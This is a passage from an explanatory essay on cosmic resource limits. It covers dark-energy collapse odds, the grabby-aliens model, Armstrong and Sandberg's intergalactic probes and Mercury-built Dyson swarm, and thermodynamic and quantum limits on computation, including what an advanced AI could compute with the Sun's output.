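where V₀ is the height of the top, m² sets how sharply the hill curves there, and λ sets how soon the slope levels out. If the result is negative, the total energy density falls as matter thins, until it reaches zero. At that moment the expansion stops, and contraction follows.

The data constrain these numbers only loosely, so the answer depends heavily on the priors, the ranges of values assumed plausible beforehand. Gialamas let the distance from the top of the hill to its lowest point range from a hundred-thousandth of the Planck mass (the natural unit for such a field) to 100 times it, with equal weight on each power of ten. For curvatures that fit the data, most distances above a tenth or two of the Planck mass give a negative minimum, so the prior puts a lot of weight on values that lead to collapse.

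The best-fitting version of the model has a positive minimum and does not collapse. Its distance is about 0.039 Planck masses, although 95 per cent of the probability lies above about 0.08. It also requires the field to have started within 10⁻⁴⁶ Planck masses of the top, which nobody has explained. In this version, w is about −0.14 today, so the acceleration would have paused, contrary to the June rebuttal. The fit used the Dark Energy Survey's supernova data from before their recalibration.

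The 93.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the odds that the universe will collapse, though it is a fair answer to a narrower question. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a "remote possibility", and Gialamas notes that his probability does not indicate when contraction would begin. The model's equations suggest that, in the worst case, the expansion would take something like a billion years to stop. That case uses the most negative present-day energy within the 2025 fit's 95 per cent range.

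### Other civilisations

Even if dark energy is constant, another civilisation may reach most of the galaxies first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how soon that would happen. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at one common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and keep them until they meet another grabby civilisation. In the model, no new grabby civilisation can arise inside territory already taken.

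The model starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared remarkably early. Suppose advanced life requires n hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing all of them by a given time then grows as that time to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so on this reasoning most advanced life should appear on old planets around small stars, long after today.

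Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have appeared before then.

The model has three adjustable numbers, and they estimate each from a different fact:

- The power n comes from Earth's history. If Earth had about 5.4 billion years for its hard steps, each step, and the time left over at the end, should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years that remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life suggest about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about 12. They settle on 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
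- The overall rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date. They treat it as a typical moment for such a civilisation to begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow civilisations would show up as huge altered regions, larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so observers who could see them mostly no longer have an empty region to observe from. They conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

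From these numbers they estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet one of these civilisations after roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

The paper's galaxy count is about twice Ord's, which puts some 40 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Our share would be less than a thousandth of that, and at the low end about one part in 400,000. This would change the total far more than dark energy is likely to. The distant future of dark energy would also have almost no effect on the supply, because the borders would close within about two billion years, long before the expansion cut anybody off.

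Neighbours also increase the loss from waiting. Suppose a civilisation would meet its neighbours after a time T if it set out now, but it waits for a time d first. The neighbours keep expanding during the delay, so the civilisation's final radius shrinks by a fraction d/(2T) and its volume by about 3d/(2T). For the range of meeting times above, a civilisation that delayed by 50 million years could lose between 4 and 33 per cent of its territory, compared with 1 per cent in an empty universe.

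### Objections to the grabby model

Much of the argument is anthropic, meaning that it draws conclusions about the universe from the fact that we exist here and now. Humans are not a grabby civilisation and may never become one, so using our date as a sample of when such civilisations begin is odd. Hanson and colleagues answer with an analogy. Someone on a strange planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth, has learned that its gravity is weak, whether or not they jump. They argue that our date is similarly informative as long as we have some chance of becoming grabby soon.

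That reply works only if our date is typical of such dates, which they assume but cannot check. The puzzle depends on a similar assumption, that we should expect to be typical of all advanced life that will ever exist. Anyone who rejects this reasoning does not need to explain why we are early, and loses the main reason to believe in the deadline. Philosophers have not agreed on the right rule for such reasoning. The paper mentions one popular rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Here it raises the estimated ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations.

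A more ordinary explanation is that planets around small stars may be uninhabitable, because many of them always keep the same face to their star, suffer violent flares or lose their air early. If so, most long-lived planets can't host life and we are not very early. Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle remains unless small stars are excluded almost completely. Excluding them, they say, assumes that advanced life can follow only a path like Earth's, whereas ocean worlds would escape most of these problems. But by their own calculation, with six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans can still be around the 10th percentile, which is early but not astonishing. The case for grabby aliens therefore depends a good deal on whether small stars can host advanced life.

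Critics can also question whether expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilisations that capture the light of whole galaxies, but not against machines that spread quietly. Ord describes how a patient civilisation could stay hidden by delaying any visible activity until its light could no longer give it away. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes were subtle, we could not infer the speed of expansion from the sky, and they suggest searching for faint circular borders. Slower expansion would not delay meetings between civilisations, because they would also be closer together, but halving the speed would cut each one's territory to an eighth.

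The model simplifies how advanced life appears over time, and the paper acknowledges that this simplification works worst if humanity is among the first to appear. In those cases we would wait longest for neighbours and get the most galaxies, so the high end of the paper's range is the least reliable.

### What holds either way

Neither uncertainty affects the resources near home. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. On their model, the solar system and most probably the whole galaxy are free for whoever leaves Earth first. Unless dark energy causes a rip or a collapse, it will have no noticeable effect on the solar system or the galaxy for many billions of years.

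The supply beyond the galaxy could be thousands of times smaller than the standard estimate and still be enormous. The low end of the grabby range is 100,000 average galaxies, which would contain about 10 trillion stars if each had 100 million, as the paper assumes. Ord's totals imply far more stars per galaxy. If a collapse left only a billion years for travel, light could still reach nearly 4 million galaxies, assuming Ord's density of galaxies.

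Even with neighbours on the way, waiting a year would lose at most about one part in 130 million of the reachable resources. The case for waiting tens of millions of years is weaker, because it assumes that nobody else is coming. Plans that need trillions of undisturbed years are the most vulnerable, because a rip or a collapse would end them and current data cannot rule out either.

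## What it takes to send machines to other galaxies

A civilisation can use distant galaxies only if it can build spacecraft that travel at a large fraction of light speed and stop on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that one solar system could supply such craft for every galaxy within reach, and that launching them would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. Their paper was about why we see no aliens. If crossing between galaxies is this easy, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes their absence harder to explain.

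They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when anyone will build it. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calls the result a striking example of the method, but complains that almost nobody has estimated how long advanced AI systems would need to develop such technology.

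### A factory small enough to send

The plan relies on self-replicating probes, which multiply once they arrive. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains that these probes are attractive because the home system has to provide resources only for the first generation, and each destination supplies the material and energy for the next.

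Armstrong and Sandberg call the part that arrives the replicator, and assume that it weighs 30 grams. They base this figure on an analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh a gram. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. The information a replicator carries would add little weight, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits. Their upper bound is 500 tons, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using conservative technology. That design would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly.

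An acorn, however, starts with soil, water and air, and an oak doesn't have to refine metal or build a launcher. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that a realistic replicator would be a collection of different robots and probes that can reproduce only as a group. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), by contrast, describes self-replication as a near-term capability for humanity. But nobody has a working design at 30 grams, so the rest of the calculation uses both masses.

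### Stopping at the far end

A launcher at home can push the probe, but nothing waits at the destination to catch it, so it has to carry a rocket for braking. Suppose the rocket expels its exhaust at speed u and must shed speed v. If m₁ is the mass that arrives, the mass at launch is

m₀ = m₁ exp[ artanh(v/c) / (u/c) ]

The exhaust speed u depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy: u/c = √(2η − η²). Allowing for some losses, Armstrong and Sandberg get exhaust speeds of 4.0 per cent of light speed for fission, 8.4 per cent for fusion and 57 per cent for antimatter. To brake from 80 per cent of light speed, a fusion probe must start with about e¹³ times its final mass, since artanh(0.8)/0.084 is about 13. That ratio is roughly 450,000, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 14 tons.

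| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 tons | 20 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 80% | 32 million tons | 14 tons | 0.2 kg |
| 99% | 3 × 10²⁴ tons | 1.3 billion tons | 3.2 kg |

The heaviest combination of propulsion and speed would need a probe with more mass than Jupiter, so Armstrong and Sandberg pair each type of propulsion with one speed and round the masses up. Their fission probe travels at 50 per cent of light speed and has a mass of 35 tons, the fusion probe travels at 80 per cent and has a mass of 15 tons, and the antimatter probe travels at 99 per cent and has a mass of 5 kg. They add a 1 kg probe with no main engine for galaxies so distant that the expansion of space will have removed most of the probe's speed by the time it arrives.

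### Dust

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can repair any damage smaller than this, and that it folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. A probe of cross-section A that travels a distance d through space with a density ρ of dangerous grains meets dAρ of them on average. Its chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ), so one expected arrival requires exp(dAρ) launches.

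A probe sent to the farthest targets, 4.09 billion parsecs away (misprinted once in the paper as "megaParsecs"), would hit an average of 3.4 dangerous grains. That requires 31 launches per galaxy, which the paper rounds up to 40. At the two lower speeds, it assumes two launches per galaxy.

They describe the 40 launches as a guarantee, but at the greatest distance each probe has only a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, so all 40 would fail about 27 per cent of the time. At half that distance, the risk of losing all 40 is about 1 in 3,000.

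The number of launches needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. If there were ten times as many large grains, reaching the farthest galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes each. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that this much dust could make it hard even to leave the Local Group, but their own formula implies a less severe limit. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser 2014), Sandberg put the range of a single probe at about 1.2 billion parsecs and said that doubling the dust halves it. Even 36 times as much dust would leave the local supercluster within range.

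Dust inside the Milky Way is a more serious obstacle. Sandberg said it can be millions of times denser than dust between galaxies, which cuts a probe's range to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light years. Most of the dust lies in a thin layer along the galaxy's disc, so a probe can clear it quickly only by leaving at a steep angle. The paper's remedy is to launch from staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. Getting there would take about ten thousand years, during which the expansion of the universe would put only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

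Shielding might make the detour unnecessary, but the evidence for it comes from much slower craft. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) cites simulations, not yet tested by experiment, in which a centimetre of graphite or quartz stops all but the largest dust grains at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a craft one centimetre wide, travelling to the nearest star at 20 per cent of light speed, would need a shield weighing from 2 to more than 10 grams.

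### The energy bill

Power for the launch comes from a Dyson swarm around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launcher transfers half of this to the probes, which leaves about 6 × 10²⁵ watts. A 15-ton probe at 80 per cent of light speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies in range takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which is six hours of that power. This well-known six-hour figure therefore already includes the losses in the swarm and the launcher.

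| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No main engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Number of probes | 230 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy (joules) | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Launch time, 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

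The figures in the last column are too low, because they assume that probes without engines are sent to every galaxy, including nearby ones where they could not stop. In the antimatter column, making the fuel accounts for only about a seventh of the total, if producing antimatter wastes little energy.

Each replicator that arrives would build its own swarm and send probes to every star in its galaxy, so two or three generations would be enough to reach everything. Aiming at clusters instead of single galaxies could reduce the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

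A launcher powered only by the sunlight that falls on Earth could still send the whole fusion fleet, but it would take about 1.5 million years to collect the needed energy, which the Sun puts out in six hours. Less than a thousandth of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach during that time.

### Heavier payloads and worse engines

Armstrong and Sandberg say the two weakest parts of their design are rocket efficiency and dust. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of launch mass to arriving mass. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that with a 500-ton replicator and a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient, the launches would take a billion years. By then the expansion of the universe would have put a fifth of the galaxies out of reach.

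The fastest fission and fusion engines that Bailer-Jones surveys exist only as designs, and their exhaust speeds are lower than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. A proposed direct fusion drive would have an exhaust speed of 5 per cent of light speed. With that engine, a probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed would need a mass of about 100,000 tons, mostly fuel, to brake a 30-gram replicator, and the launches would take five years instead of six hours. Daedalus, a 1970s design powered by small fusion explosions, would have an exhaust speed of 3.3 per cent of light speed, and the launches would take some 400,000 years. The fastest fission design would reach only 1.7 per cent. Braking from half of light speed with it would require about 250,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg expect Mercury to contain.

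A civilisation with poor engines could send its probes more slowly instead. The same fuel load would bring the fission probe to a stop from 23 per cent of light speed, and the direct fusion probe from 57 per cent. The slower probes could reach fewer galaxies, but still a great many.

Engine weight may matter more than the weight of the replicator. The mass that arrives includes the engine that does the final braking. Armstrong and Sandberg allow almost no mass for this engine, because they assume the rocket consumes its own structure as it slows. The fission engine that Bailer-Jones describes weighs 110 tons, and a fission engine can't shrink to a few grams because it needs a minimum amount of fuel to sustain a chain reaction. If 110 tons had to arrive, the fission launch would take about two centuries instead of half an hour, even with Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speed.

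Fuel also has to survive the journey. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so only about a seventh of it would be left after 2 billion years, and the paper does not account for this. The paper's fusion calculation uses deuterium and tritium. Tritium has a half-life of only about 12 years, but it happens to decay into helium-3. Bailer-Jones explains that deuterium and helium-3 make a better rocket fuel than deuterium and tritium do, because their reaction products are electrically charged and a magnetic nozzle can direct them.

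The rest of the machine is harder to judge. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a cargo able to lie inert between stars could probably do so between galaxies, but it would have to last billions of years instead of perhaps thousands. By comparison, Voyager 1, launched in 1977, will stop working within a few years.

A magnetic sail could solve most of the braking problem. It is a superconducting loop whose field drags against charged particles in the destination galaxy, and Sandberg cited a calculation that it could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed in about two centuries. Bailer-Jones notes that such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tons, so they are impractical for a 30-gram payload but suit a heavy one. If a 500-ton replicator carried a sail of equal weight and left at half of light speed, sending two to each galaxy in range would take about 14 hours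 of the Sun's output instead of 938 years. The project therefore doesn't require a tiny replicator, provided that magnetic braking works at these speeds.

### Getting up to speed

The launcher is the vaguest part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a line of electromagnets. But even if a fusion probe could withstand a million times Earth's gravity, reaching 80 per cent of light speed would take a barrel six million kilometres long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon. Sandberg later called such launchers "feasible but cumbersome" and preferred lasers.

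A laser at home can push a reflective sail, so the craft does not have to carry its power source and the rocket equation does not apply. At low speeds, this method wastes most of its energy. By Bailer-Jones's figures, getting a ten-gram sail to 8.5 per cent of light speed takes 11 gigawatt-hours of light, of which about 8 per cent becomes the sail's kinetic energy. That share rises with speed, to about two thirds for a perfect mirror at 80 per cent of light speed, so an overall efficiency of a half is not absurd if the laser wastes little energy.

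Engineers are still far from building one. The beam spreads with distance, so it has to accelerate the sail within minutes, and Bailer-Jones calculates that even a 100-gigawatt laser would need a telescope array about a kilometre across. The most powerful long-running lasers today produce about a megawatt. Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known project to develop such a system, planned sails about 5 metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The project is now on hold, according to Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026).

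### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. One square kilometre of solar panels would need about 200 trillion years to supply that much energy, but the miners can turn what they dig up into more collectors and use the extra power to dig faster.

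The plan starts with a one-square-kilometre solar array on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts material into space, and half of that material becomes collectors. It takes five years from digging up a load of rock to having the collectors in orbit.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. The first array receives 9 billion watts, converts 3 billion of them into usable power and uses 300 million of that to lift material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so the array can lift 33 kilograms per second, or about 5 million tons in five years. Half of that material becomes 670 square kilometres of collectors, which enter orbit between year 5 and year 10.

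During those years the swarm averages about 340 square kilometres, so it lifts 340 times as much material as the first array did. By year 15, about 226,000 square kilometres are in place. From then on, the swarm grows roughly 140-fold every five years. If the project began with a hundred square kilometres instead of one, it would finish less than five years sooner.

In the paper's calculation, Mercury has been completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days. About 99 per cent of the material is removed in the last four years, according to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author rebuilt the model. Growth this fast also gives an early starter an advantage. The author estimates that someone who began four years after a rival's collectors had started to multiply would need about 80 times the rival's initial investment to catch up.

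### Heat and thinner collectors

The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the mining equipment would melt in the last few years of this schedule. If all the Sun's power went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000.

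These temperatures cap the power that miners can use. Even if only half of the energy became waste heat, taking the planet apart would require about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin and 850 years at 2,000. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If all the rest heated the planet, both times would be nine times as long. The objection is sound, and the 31-year figure holds only if there is some way of getting rid of the heat.

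But a launch needs only part of the swarm. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that collectors to capture one per cent of the Sun's output would take about 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass. With Mercury's surface radiating waste heat at 2,000 kelvin, miners could lift that much in about 10 years if half the energy they used became heat, or 90 years if nine tenths did. A swarm of that size could launch the fusion fleet in 25 days.

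Collectors could also be much thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg think the likeliest design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. Without the struts, enough film to surround the Sun would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt. Asteroids are scattered and cold, so mining them spreads out the heat. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers them a likelier source than Mercury and estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, a range it describes as a subjective opinion. It also says that five years per collector is too slow for advanced robots, but that the original model leaves out refining and infrastructure.

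Keeping a swarm working is a separate problem. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that the members of an unguided swarm would eventually collide, and the fragments would grind down the rest. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that some arrangements of orbiting reflectors stay in place without active control, and that stacking the orbits in parallel could reduce collisions. Long-term stability matters little to an AI that only wants to launch probes, since it could finish within weeks using a small part of a swarm. An AI that wanted the Sun's power for its own computers would have reason to complete the swarm and maintain it for billions of years.

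## How much computation matter and energy can buy

An AI that enclosed the Sun would have about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to run its computers. How much it could compute would depend on how much energy each step turns into heat and how much matter is available to build computers. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but no minimum for computation that erases nothing. An AI with good enough engineering might therefore run short of material for computers before it ran short of power.

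### The cost of erasing a bit

The minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. For W equally likely arrangements, it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. The surroundings must then gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell has lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the reset must give off at least

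Q = kT ln 2

Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961, and physicists now call it the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the cosmic microwave background, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, less than a hundredth as much. Dividing the Sun's power output by either figure gives the maximum number of bits that power could erase each second at that temperature.

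| Temperature | Least heat per erased bit (joules) | Bits the Sun's output could erase per second | Radius of a sphere that could radiate the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun |
| 50 K | 4.8 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁴⁷ | 62 times |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ | 30,000 times, or half a light year |
| 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | no finite size |

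These are upper bounds because they are based on converting all sunlight into useful work. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) allows for a loss of about a tenth and also gives roughly 10⁴⁷ bits per second for a swarm at 290 kelvin.

Computing at low temperatures is difficult because it requires a large radiating area, as the last column of the table shows. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a swarm at 50 kelvin could erase six times as many bits as one at 300 kelvin but would need 1,300 times the radiating area. A surface at the same temperature as the background gets rid of no heat. One old proposal is to nest several shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it, but Scharf and Witkowski cite later work that found little or no advantage in some circumstances.

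Refrigeration doesn't avoid the problem either. Moving heat from a cold processor to warmer surroundings takes work, so even a perfect refrigerator releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit erased, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) makes this point about hardware that runs at 0.015 kelvin on a planet at 300 kelvin.

### A test of the limit, and the distance to it

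Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe an experiment that approached the limit with a one-bit memory. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. The laser switched rapidly between two spots, creating two traps side by side. The bead counted as 0 when it was in the left trap and as 1 when it was in the right.

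To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, moved the water to drag the bead left, and raised the barrier again, following the same procedure wherever the bead had started. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. Slower erasures gave off less heat, and the excess over the limit shrank in inverse proportion to the time taken. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted limit of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. By their fit, a ten-second erasure gave off about twice the limit.

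The limit holds only on average. In some runs the random jostling of the water did part of the work, and the bead gave off less heat than the limit or even absorbed some. The average for the slowest runs was also a little below the limit, but the bead ended up in the wrong trap about one time in five in those runs, and the minimum heat for such unreliable erasure is lower. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong and Lambson, 2014) reports a second test, with tiny magnets that engineers might use in real memories. The heat matched the limit to within two standard deviations.

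Commercial chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists NVIDIA's R200, a 2026 AI accelerator, at about 2.5 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 14 million times the limit at 300 kelvin. That ratio overstates the inefficiency, because one arithmetic operation involves many operations on single bits. Scharf and Witkowski estimate, very roughly, that an operation on n-bit numbers takes n² bit operations, or 16 for four-bit numbers. On that basis, the chip uses nearly a million times the limit per bit operation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the gap for modern logic gates at between a thousand and a million times, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* gives a typical figure of 100,000.

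Sharma assumes that real workloads get 10¹² arithmetic operations from each joule. At that efficiency, the Sun's whole output could power 3.8 × 10³⁸ operations per second. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ per second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, that equals about 4 × 10²² brains. Scharf and Witkowski estimate that computers at the Landauer limit could do about 10⁴⁴ operations per second on the same power, or roughly 260,000 times more. On Earth, waste heat would limit computing long before the supply of sunlight did.

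### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in. Engineers call an operation reversible if its output always determines its input, as with a NOT gate, whose input is always the opposite of its output. The second law sets no minimum heat for reversible operations.

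Reversible operations are enough for any computation. One of them, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits, so no information is lost.

A computer built this way fills up with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy the design was meant to save. Charles Bennett of IBM found a solution in 1973. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes the machine as borrowing energy for each operation and returning it afterwards.

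In practice, reversible computing still has several limits. One is memory. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) studies a long computation on a machine that can save only a few of its intermediate states. The machine can free up space by undoing earlier steps, but it must redo some of them later. With room for S saved states, it can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps and still clean up its memory without erasing. Each extra saved state doubles the maximum number of steps but nearly triples the number of operations. With Bennett's method, a computation of a million steps needs room for only 21 saved states but takes about 3.5 billion operations.

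Erasing occasionally often uses less energy. Suppose there is room for four saved states and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible operation. A long computation then uses the least energy by repeating a cycle of nine reversible operations, which advance it four steps, and one erasure. Each cycle uses 17 units of energy, compared with 36 if the computer erases after every step. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that repeating a reversible block followed by a single erasure minimizes the energy used in any long computation of this kind. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible operation, the blocks shrink to one step and reversibility saves nothing.

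Computing faster also takes more energy. A real machine has to push each operation forward, and pushing faster produces more heat, as dragging the bead quickly did in the experiment. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that even an ideal erasure must exceed the Landauer limit if it takes a finite time. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing reversible circuits, reports that an operation in such a circuit wastes about half as much energy if it takes twice as long.

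Even a computer that runs very slowly must use some energy, because heat, radiation and quantum effects occasionally flip its stored bits. It can detect and correct these errors, but doing so leaves a record that it must erase to reuse the space. An error rate of ε bits per second therefore requires at least εkT ln 2 watts. New memory has a similar energy requirement, because it must be set to a known state before use.

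Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that the losses from friction and errors together imply a best speed. If an operation takes a time τ, the loss from friction is a/τ and the loss from errors is bτ, where a and b depend on the hardware. The total loss is smallest when τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). Better engineering can lower a and b, but no known machine makes them zero.

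Reversible chips are still at an early stage of development. Vaire Computing, a London startup, tested one called Ice River in August 2025. According to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a standard processor. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the power supply that recovers the energy is on the chip itself. The saving is small compared with a gap of perhaps 100,000 times, but the chip shows that hardware can reuse some of its energy.

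### How fast matter can compute

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a computer can work, even if it wastes nothing. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a state that one can reliably tell apart from the last (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ operations per second

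The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up. The way the designer divides the energy among the parts does not change the total number of operations per second, because a thousand gates sharing it equally would each run a thousand times more slowly than one gate that had it all.

Lloyd applied the limit to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as energy, by E = mc², it has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and can perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. But such a machine would have turned its matter into radiation and would resemble a small thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the entire output of the Sun.

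Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is about 50 billion times slower than the ultimate limit, but it is the more useful figure for judging what an AI could build because it doesn't require controlling an explosion.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same formula to the observable universe, multiplying its energy by its age and dividing by ħ. By this estimate, the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

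### A limit on the whole future

Krauss and Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that accelerating expansion makes the total amount of computation finite, even if the universe lasts forever, because it leaves a finite supply of energy and stops the universe from cooling to absolute zero.

They imagine a civilisation that sends self-replicating machines outwards at close to light speed. The machines convert whatever matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only radiation sent from within half the distance to the event horizon can reach home, so the civilisation can harvest only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. Expansion also stretches the returning light, which removes seven eighths of its energy on average. In a simplified universe that already expands exponentially, the civilisation would collect 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷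 joules.

The horizon also gives off a faint glow, much as a black hole does. Its temperature is ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A computer could stay colder than this only by constantly using energy. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Krauss and Starkman add that reaching this number takes only about 400 doublings, so computing power that doubled every 18 months would have to stop growing within 600 years.

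If the machines stayed where they are and sent back only their results, they would avoid the loss in transmission. But each would have a limited time before cosmic expansion cut it off, and together they could do about a sixth as much computation as the central computer.

Two assumptions lower this limit. The first is that only results that reach one place count. An AI that didn't need to receive results from its distant machines could use everything in Ord's affectable universe. The second is that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, whereas a reversible computer could carry out many operations for each bit it erased. Errors would still use up the energy eventually, so the total would be finite, but it could be far larger than 10¹²⁰.

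### Matter as fuel and matter as hardware

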